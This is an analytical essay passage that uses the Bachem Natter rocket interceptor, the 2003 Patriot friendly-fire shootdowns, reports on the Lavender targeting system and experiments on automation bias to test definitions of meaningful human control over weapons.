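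A Natter pilot would have saved nothing by refusing to fire. The pilot of an ordinary fighter who holds his fire keeps his ammunition and his aircraft, and can make a second pass or come back tomorrow, so when he is in doubt it is often sensible to wait. A Natter pilot who waited more than a few seconds would have wasted the mission. Bachem estimated that one airframe would take 600 man-hours to build, not counting the engine. That work would have achieved only a climb and a parachute descent, and the bombers would have flown on to their target.

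This made it reasonable to fire on weak evidence. In an ordinary fighter, a pilot who thinks he has a 10% chance of hitting might wait until he can get closer or find a better angle. A Natter pilot near the end of his window won't get another shot, so he should fire at those odds unless he has a positive reason not to. The pilot could still refuse to fire, but the design removed most of the ordinary reasons for refusing.

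The pilot could also have been sent at the wrong target. If he saw German aircraft ahead, he could have saved their crews by not firing. It is harder to say how a frightened man with minimal training would have behaved when the ground crew had told him that bombers were coming and he had only a few seconds to disagree. None of the accounts mentions a rule on when he should hold his fire.

### A pilot in place of a homing device

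A homing device has to repeatedly detect the target, measure how far it lies from the direction of flight, and steer to reduce the difference until the weapon arrives. German engineers had no such device ready, so the Natter's pilot was to do the job with his eyes and hands.

Gooden (2021), in *Fundamental Lessons of the First Human Vertical Rocket Flight*, agrees with Bachem that the climb needed an autopilot. He reports that in early April 1945 a fully operational Natter carrying a dummy climbed into the lower stratosphere under a three-axis autopilot, and that the dummy and the rear fuselage came down safely on separate parachutes. This is good evidence that the automatic climb could work, at least once. It did not test the part of the flight that needed a person, because there was no target to find or aim at.

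Bachem therefore gave the autopilot the work that a person could not manage and left the pilot the work that no available instrument could do. By this reasoning, a working seeker would have removed the need for a pilot, and with him the cockpit, the armour and the awkward escape procedure. Gatland wrote that as radar guidance improved, the human element would disappear and the ordinary fighter would become obsolete. He treated this as a technical matter and did not raise the question of who would then decide to attack.

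When a person is there for accuracy, the designers have no reason to give him more time than he needs to aim. If he could aim in four seconds, a ten-second window would add six seconds of flying by hand and more room for error. The designers also have no reason to tell him anything that doesn't help him hit the target. To them, a pilot who decides not to fire looks much like a homing device that has failed to lock on.

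Whatever the reason for putting him aboard, the Natter's pilot could still have exercised judgement, just as a lorry driver hired to steer can still brake for a child. For example, he could have recognised a German aircraft and been horrified at the thought of shooting it down. No homing device of the 1940s could have done that.

The objection is reasonable, but the lorry driver has had months of practice at noticing children, and she can stop. The pilot's ability to judge depended on time, information and experience, and the plan gave him only as much of each as he needed to aim. In most attacks this would have made no difference, because a pilot looking for something to hit and a pilot looking for a proper target would both have picked the nearest bomber. It would have mattered in the rare cases when the launch was a mistake, and a pilot who was there for his judgement would have needed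 preparation for those cases above all.

### The training and the volunteers

Kay describes a plan to give Natter pilots with little or no flying experience only rudimentary instruction in flight and gunnery. Hannover-Laatzen Aviation Museum's *Theoretically superlative… The Bachem Ba 349 'Natter'* (2023) explains that training could be limited to the few seconds between the autopilot's control and the parachute jump.

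Bachem had reduced how much a pilot needed to learn, but the few seconds of the attack still required the hardest flying of the mission. A beginner would have had to take over an unfamiliar rocket aircraft at 800 km/h, pick out a target, and hold a fixed sight on it while judging the range by eye. Experienced pilots flying the Me 262 found a similar task difficult.

As Kay points out, realistic training was next to impossible in an aircraft that destroyed itself after every flight. Each full rehearsal would have used up a Natter and required a parachute jump. A trainee could have learned the controls and the escape drill on the ground, and perhaps practised aiming in another aircraft, but his first complete attack would probably have been a real one. He would have had no earlier chance to hold his fire and find out afterwards whether he had been right.

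On 27 January 1945, eight pilots volunteered for the first operational flights, code-named Operation Krokus, and on 5 February they started getting to know the Natter at Bachem's factory in Waldsee. Sieber died less than four weeks later, but their training continued until the beginning of April, and Smithsonian magazine reports that further pilots volunteered despite the danger. The volunteers had plenty of time to decide whether to accept the risk to themselves, but they could not decide in advance whether a particular target was the right one.

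Accounts conflict about what happened next. According to Coletti's Combat Aircraft, ten Natters were deployed near Kirchheim unter Teck in April. Kay repeats a story that pilots there stood on alert day after day while no American bombers came within range, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. In a more detailed version, the volunteers expected to fly three Natters on 20 April, Hitler's birthday, and did not know that the launch pads were still unfinished. American tanks drove into Kirchheim that day, and the group retreated to Waldsee.

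## Whether the pilot's role meets the definitions of meaningful human control

The plan for the Natter fell short of meaningful human control, but it broke no rule, because campaigners and scholars began to define the term almost seventy years after the last Natter launch. The definitions are still useful for examining the pilot's job because each lists what a person needs, besides a trigger, to have meaningful control over a weapon.

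### Four accounts of the standard

Article 36's 2013 policy paper set three requirements for meaningful human control, which *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) quotes in full. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular target was proposed, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

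*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, expands the group's earlier list to four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the setting. A person must act in time, with some possibility of timely intervention afterwards. There must also be accountability "to a certain standard". Roff and Moyes apply these elements to each attack, so a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks within it.

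Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armed forces already used without controversy and asked what kept people in control of them. They found three essential components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, the weapon's design and testing and the operators' training ensure effective control over its use.

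*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to people and machines acting together, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* requires the whole system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it.

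Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), start from the objections that autonomous weapons may break the laws of war, leave nobody to punish, and violate the dignity of the people they kill. From each objection they derive a role that the human must fill in every case. The "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The "accountability attractor" meets the legal conditions for criminal responsibility. The "moral agency enactor" ensures that no machine makes the decision to kill.

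### What the pilot would have known

The pilot's best claim to control is that he would have seen what he was shooting at. Horowitz and Scharre consider a modern pilot to be in control even when he fires at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers for information. The Natter's pilot would have had a four-engined bomber in front of him and known why it was a target.

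He would also have known enough to judge that the attack was lawful. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) explains that the laws of war apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so the attack's lawfulness did not depend on whether Germany's cause was just. An enemy bomber on a raid is a military target, and civilians would have been very unlikely to be flying beside it. But the wreckage and any rockets that missed would have come down on Germany, and he could not have judged the danger to people below.

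The pilot would have known much less about his weapon. The ring-and-bead sight was fully transparent, but he could hardly have checked the autopilot's course. No one could have told him from experience how a Natter behaved when it fired its rockets.

### The firing act and the time for it

The firing button met Article 36's demand for a positive action. Roff and Moyes add that the person must act while the information is still relevant. The pilot would have met this condition better than anyone else involved, because he could see for himself, while the ground crew had to rely on a forecast. Roff and Moyes set no minimum time, and write that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the possible harm.

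The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which takes part in the UN debate, set much stricter conditions in 2014. These conditions, which Horowitz and Scharre also quote, include full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely side effects, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. The pilot would not have met the first two. He would have had perhaps three to seventeen seconds between handover and firing, and needed most of that to aim. He could have called off the attack only before he pressed the button.

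Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any weapon in history would satisfy these conditions. Since the catapult, armies have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area and have launched projectiles they could not call back. This is a good objection to requiring "full" awareness and a way to abort after launch, but a weaker one to requiring time to deliberate, because a catapult crew could usually think before firing.

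A better example is their fighter pilot, who may have only seconds to decide but whom they still consider in control. They also mention soldiers entering a room, who may have a fraction of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian. If these people control their weapons, having little time to decide does not by itself mean that the Natter's pilot lacked control. But fighter pilots and soldiers have usually done much of their thinking beforehand, in training.

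### Testing and training

Horowitz and Scharre explain that an operator can control even a missile that nobody can recall after launch, if training has taught the operator how the weapon will behave in particular conditions, what its limits are, and therefore when to use it. The Natter's pilot would have lacked this understanding, because Bachem's team had never tested an attack and the planned training was rudimentary. The role therefore fails Horowitz and Scharre's third component.

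The Natter also fails Roff and Moyes's requirement that the technology be predictable and reliable. They want a weapon to degrade gracefully, so that a fault does not become a catastrophe, and the Natter's boosters were too unreliable for that. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which merges the competing definitions into one framework, includes poor training among the reasons a person may not understand the system they are supposed to control.

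These faults bear on control as well as effectiveness, because catching a mistaken launch within seconds takes practice, and none of the accounts of the training mentions any. Bad shooting alone arguably made the Natter ineffective rather than uncontrolled, since a beginner who fires at a bomber and misses has probably hurt nobody, though he may endanger people on the ground.

The Natter also shows why a person's formal place in the firing process is not a sufficient test of meaningful human control. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) adapts a five-level scale by Noel Sharkey. At L1, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At L2, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. From L3 on, the program selects the target, with a person in the loop at L3, on the loop at L4 and out of the loop at L5. The Natter belongs at L1, because the pilot was to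 choose the bomber and fire.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally require L1 or L2, but would accept L3 against crewed targets in places without civilians. The Natter's pilot therefore had at least as much formal control as they require. However, they also want operators to receive understandable information from the weapon and training in its limits, and a weapon at the top of the scale can fail both requirements.

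### Whether the Natter would have responded to reasons

Tracking applies to the ground crew, autopilot and pilot together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not believe it if it were false. They give the example of a television viewer who sees Federer about to beat Nadal at Wimbledon and concludes that Federer has won this year's final. He has won, but because of rain the broadcaster was showing last year's match. The viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

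A weapon tracks human reasons if different reasons or facts would have changed its behaviour. If the bombers had turned for home before the Natter arrived, the pilot would almost certainly have held his fire, because he would have had nothing to aim at. He would probably also have held his fire if the aircraft ahead had been German, provided he recognised them in time. If the ground crew had discovered during the climb that the launch was a mistake, they might have warned him by radio, but none of the accounts mentions a recall signal.

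Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe an image-recognition program that correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A Natter pilot could have made a similar mistake by firing at any large aircraft ahead because the ground crew had told him to expect bombers. He would have attacked the right target after every correct launch, so an observer could not have distinguished him from a pilot who checked until a launch was mistaken.

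As a fail-safe, the pilot could have prevented a mistaken launch from becoming a mistaken attack, but we do not know how reliably. He had much less power over a mechanical failure. If the Natter went out of control during the climb, refusing to fire would not have stopped it from crashing with its fuel and rockets on board.

Good tracking would not have made the attack right either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, which is relevant to the Natter because Himmler ordered it.

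### Who would have been responsible for a mistake

None of the accounts of the Natter explains who would have been held responsible if a pilot had shot down a German aircraft. The ground crew would have misidentified it and launched the Natter, the autopilot would have flown the pilot towards it, and the designers would have given him only seconds to notice the mistake. But he would have pressed the button, so an investigation might well have started with him.

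In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about Elish's work, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

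Whether the Natter's pilot would have been in that position depends on the mistake he made. If he had recognised a German aircraft and fired anyway, it would have been fair to blame him, because he controlled the decision that went wrong. If he had failed to recognise it in three seconds, after training that never covered the possibility, most of the blame would have belonged to the people who launched him and designed his job.

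After Sieber's death, Bachem and his team looked for the fault mainly in the aircraft, not the pilot. Going Postal's doubtful story that Sieber had the automatic guidance switched off is closer to Elish's pattern, although the blog also discusses the stuck booster.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the person who serves as an "accountability attractor" to have enough control for punishment to be just, which distinguishes the role from a crumple zone. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A pilot who knowingly attacked the wrong aircraft would have met that requirement, but one who made an honest mistake in the last three seconds would not have, even if blaming him was convenient.

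Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also look for responsibility in a person's earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, they argue that a pilot should check in advance whether an aircraft will allow him to do his duty. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible when he cannot act. The Natter volunteers had several weeks to get to know the aircraft at Waldsee, but they could not try out an attack, so it would be hard to blame them for not making this check.

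Responsibility would then fall on the designers and commanders, but tracing requires one person to both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where two groups each meet only one of these requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The Natter could have had the same problem. Bachem's engineers knew how unreliable the aircraft was, but they may have regarded the decision to fire as the pilot's. The pilot would have known that the decision was his, but not how the aircraft would behave. None of the accounts records what either thought, so we cannot tell whether the Natter would have met the tracing condition.

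### The freedom not to fire

The pilot most clearly fulfilled Amoroso and Tamburrini's third role, because a person rather than a machine would have decided to kill. They cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether its target should live or die, and that this deeply disrespects the target.

Shany and Shereshevsky make a related argument. They object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons could follow the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better, because those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to. A soldier can let a lawful target go out of compassion, on principle or on a whim, while an autonomous weapon may use all the force the law allows.

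They take an example from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because of the trousers. At that moment the man seemed to him a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist".

Critics of such arguments point out that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so their emotions may cause as many deaths as they prevent. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the choice itself has value, whatever the motive. They admit that giving up that choice might be justified if a machine greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that their argument would be weaker against a machine that imitated human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

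The Natter's pilot would have had this freedom, but he would have been much less likely than Orwell to use it out of compassion. Orwell was about a hundred yards from a man whose clothes he could see. The pilot would have seen a distant aircraft, and probably nobody inside it. He would also have believed that the bombers were about to attack a German target, so sparing their crews could have led to deaths on the ground.

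Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom also matters to the people under attack, who can still hope that the attacker will change his mind. The freedom might have meant little to a bomber crew, because a rocket-powered Natter climbing towards them would have looked much like a missile, and they might not have known that it had a pilot.

The freedom to refuse does not separate meaningful control from nominal control very well. The person in Article 36's example, who presses a button whenever a light comes on, can also refuse, and so would have meaningful control if that freedom were enough. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that a refusal matters only if people know what they are refusing to do. The Natter's pilot would have known that he was refusing to shoot down a bomber, so his control would have been much more meaningful than that of the person with the light. But then the quality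 of his control depends on his knowledge, and therefore on information, time and training.

### Meaningful or nominal?

The table shows how the pilot's role does under each account.

| Account | Criterion | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information | Mostly passes | He would have seen the target, but knew little about the weapon's effects below |
| | Positive action | Passes | Nothing fired unless he pressed the button |
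| | Accountability | Cannot be judged | No account describes who would have answered for a mistake |
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Fails | Unreliable boosters and no tested attack |
| | Accurate information | Partly passes | Good on the target, poor on the weapon |
| | Timely action and intervention | Narrowly passes | He would have acted on what he saw, but could not recall the rockets |
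| | Accountability | Cannot be judged | As above |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Narrowly passes | He had to choose and aim, in seconds |
| | Enough information on lawfulness | Passes | An enemy bomber on a raid is a military target |
| | Tested weapon and trained operator | Fails | No tested attack and minimal training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Partly passes | Likely in simple cases, but never demonstrated |
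| | Tracing | Cannot be judged | Nobody recorded how the people involved saw their responsibility |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fail-safe actor | Partly passes | He could hold his fire, but not stop a crash |
| | Accountability attractor | Partly passes | Fair for deliberate wrongs, but not for most mistakes |
| | Moral agency enactor | Passes | A person would have decided to kill |

The case for calling the pilot's control meaningful is fairly strong. He would have seen the target, it would have been plainly military, and nothing would have fired without him. He would have had only seconds to decide, but the same is often true of fighter pilots, and few people would deny that they control their guns.

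However, other people had chosen the attack, the place and the formation. The pilot would have spent most of his few seconds aiming, and his training was meant to prepare him to hit a target rather than judge whether he should. He would also have been under pressure to accept the target he had been brought to, as people often accept targets that a machine presents to them.

The pilot's clear view of a military target supports the first case less than it seems to, because an unguided rocket fired into the same formation would have had an equally lawful target. Four-engined bombers over Germany in 1945 were almost certainly hostile, so the pilot's judgement was rarely needed. If the same beginner had to make the same decision in the same few seconds, but in a sky that also contained airliners, few people would think he had enough control.

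Similarly, the pilot had no say in the choice of attack, but this is not strong evidence that his control was nominal, since soldiers rarely choose their battles. Horowitz and Scharre describe an assault on a building in which a senior commander sets the rules, a local commander authorises the mission and each soldier decides whether to shoot. They call each decision meaningful and hold each person responsible for their own part. Some writers would place the main control with the commanders before launch, but a pilot can control his own salvo without having planned the interception.

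The most serious problem is that the pilot had both little time and little training. A trained pilot can make use of three seconds because he has already learned what he should and should not shoot at. A beginner would need some of those seconds to work it out. He would have controlled whether the rockets fired, but would have been badly prepared to recognise when they should not. Proper training in recognition and gunnery might have given him, in the same cockpit, control close to that of an ordinary fighter pilot.

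### Is the standard too vague to use?

These mixed results might suggest that "meaningful human control" can mean almost anything. Rebecca Crootof, a law scholar, argues in *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase has wide support but no agreed requirements, which is why her three imaginary states could all endorse it. More detailed definitions do not end the dispute, since states can still argue about what counts as an "informed" decision, "sufficient" information or "proper" training. At a UN meeting in 2015, several states called the concept too vague, subjective and unclear. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a more recent philosophical paper, still describes it as relatively vague and contested in law.

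Crootof nevertheless thinks the vagueness may be useful. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and work out the details later. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, though both rules are clear only in extreme cases. When campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves are not. The rules have remained useful despite such disagreements.

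Her one firm limit is that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. She would reject any definition that prioritises control even when doing so puts soldiers and civilians in greater danger. That limit would count against keeping a pilot in the Natter purely for the sake of control. If Germany had had a guided missile that could attack the bombers just as accurately, putting a pilot on board would have risked his life for very little benefit.

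Roff and Moyes defend the open wording differently. They take "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to decide what kind of control is necessary. They think agreeing on the principle is a useful first step, because existing legal terms can be stretched too. If a state counted every strike by an autonomous weapon across a wide region as one "attack", a single human decision might cover them all. The Natter raises this problem on a smaller scale. The pilot would have controlled the attack if it was a single salvo, but if it was the whole interception, with several Natters launched at the same formation, the ground crew would have had much more control than any pilot.

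Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted in 2019 that the requirement was "little more than an empty box". They proposed to give it content by asking what the human is there to do, and then setting different rules according to what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. This is the most useful of the replies, because it offers a way to settle disputes about words like "sufficient". On this view, the pilot's training was sufficient only if it allowed him to catch the mistakes he was there to catch.

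The accounts differ mainly over which facts about the pilot's job matter. Article 36's 2013 list does not mention training, so the pilot does fairly well on it. Horowitz and Scharre consider training essential, so he fails their test. A government that endorsed meaningful human control could therefore approve or reject the Natter depending on whether its definition required training. Crootof's objection is a serious problem for the phrase alone, but much less so for a definition that states whether the operator must be trained.

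## How people use a final say when a machine brings them the target

A definition of human control cannot settle how often a person would catch the mistakes he is there to catch. Nobody ever watched a Natter pilot decide whether to fire, so the evidence has to come from later weapons and from experiments in which a machine offers a judgement and a person makes the final decision.

### What a final check is worth

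A final check prevents a wrong attack only if the person notices that it is wrong and then stops it:

wrong attacks prevented = wrong attacks proposed × share noticed × share of those stopped

The check also has a cost, because the person will sometimes stop a right attack by mistake.

Suppose a targeting system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrong. An officer notices a problem with 20 of the wrong ones (40%) and stops 15 of those (three quarters). The other 35 go ahead with her approval. She also stops 38 of the 950 correct attacks (4%). Her check is worth having if a wrong attack does more than about two and a half times as much harm as stopping a correct one (38 ÷ 15). That is easily true if a wrong attack kills a family and the correct target will still be there tomorrow, but it may not be true if the correct target is a missile on its way to a city.

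The number of times she refuses is a poor measure of how useful she is. An officer who stopped 30% of all attacks at random would prevent the same 15 wrong ones, but also 285 right ones.

When the machine is more accurate, the check prevents fewer wrong attacks. If only five of the 1,000 attacks were wrong, the same officer would prevent one or two of them and still stop about 40 right ones. She would probably also become less alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

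### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them and can launch missiles at those that look like threats. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the operator must act to launch a missile, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto a launch.

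Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated lower, in much more crowded skies, and the army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews had to defend against ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to work through every step. The army was pleased with the results and continued to rely on the automatic mode after the war.

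On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, its flight path matched a Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically (IFF, or "identification friend or foe"), got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

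The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a series of faults. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and the cockpit did not display the loss. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, although it could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have.

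The crew had about a minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, so the two accounts may measure from different moments. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The inquiry considered them fully trained, but in the wrong things. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats, not on false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

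US Central Command found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British summary states that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person fired it, but Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using the automatic mode at the time.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until somebody brought a launcher back to "ready". Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared where the missile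 should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

Nothing would have fired without the director's action, and the director either did not know or did not remember what it would do. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what they were trained to do. Elish's "moral crumple zone" fits this case better than the Tornado case, in which nobody punished the crew.

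### Why the crews trusted the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed to the crews' working conditions. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. At that ratio, even a very small error rate can make a large share of alarms false. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

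The Patriot crews' training did not match the war they fought. The Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software, which would have made sense in a heavy missile attack. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

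Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that the army already had evidence of the problem. A series of tests had shown that the computer misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not include this information. The army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The official investigations criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. Hawley later concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the procedure requires of the crew.

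Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the cause further back, to how armed forces buy and develop software, and includes the Patriot shootdowns among his four cases. The two explanations are compatible, since Hawley also warns against blaming the operators and traces their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. If designers leave a person to handle whatever the computer cannot, without working out what that will be, nobody knows what to train the person for.

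A trained crew, a minute to decide and a formal power to refuse were not enough to prevent the Patriot shootdowns. How often crews caught the computer's mistakes cannot be judged from these cases, because a false alarm that a crew recognises leaves no wreckage to investigate.

### The reports of quick approvals in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify suspected militants as targets. The Guardian's version, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, drew on six intelligence sources, four of whom said that Lavender at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was a man.

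At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. But what the officer checks matters more here than how long it takes. Fortune (2024) gives the system's known accuracy as about 90%, which would mean that 100 of every 1,000 names were wrong. If five of those 100 were women, checking that each target was male would catch those five and miss the other 95, however carefully the officer did it.

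The Israeli military (IDF) disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

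Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts. They conflict about what Lavender was, but less about the check itself, since the military describes its rules and the sources describe what people did. Officers can be required to examine each target and still spend only 20 seconds on it. However, the 20-second figure remains a serious but unproven allegation, because the sources are anonymous and Fortune could not verify what they said. Kahn and colleagues consider the story of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect" in light of later reporting by the Washington Post. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. If so, many of the errors would have come from a threshold that commanders chose in advance, and a more patient officer making the final check might not have changed much.

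American figures raise a similar question, and the facts are less disputed. The Conversation's *Gaza war* quotes a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, a US system that recommends targets. An operator using it could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US admiral Brad Cooper promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and added that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The Maven figures suggest that at least some of the time saved goes into approving more targets, though a commander could spend it on more careful checking.

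### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, as those who fired on the Tornado did, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most of the experiments test only the first form.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

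In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after it. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answers 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Whether the robot looked human made little difference, and whether it was physically in the room made none.

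These are very large effects, but "overtrust" may be too strong a word for them. Nobody told the participants that the advice was random, or whether their answers were right. In the second experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, changing their minds was sensible. Their mistake was forming that belief on so little evidence, after the robot had told them it was fallible. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task does not resemble real military target identification and that future studies should include military personnel.

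*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a task closer to air defence. The 9,000 participants, adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with partly hidden features belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

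Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is clear, but the differences are only a few percentage points. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias because it counts people who took good advice along with those who took bad advice.

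### Soldiers and specialists

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and this time took into account whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

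The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians did. This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain it. But they did not test the training itself, and the cadets were also better at the task. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, who did about as well as if they had guessed and so had good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

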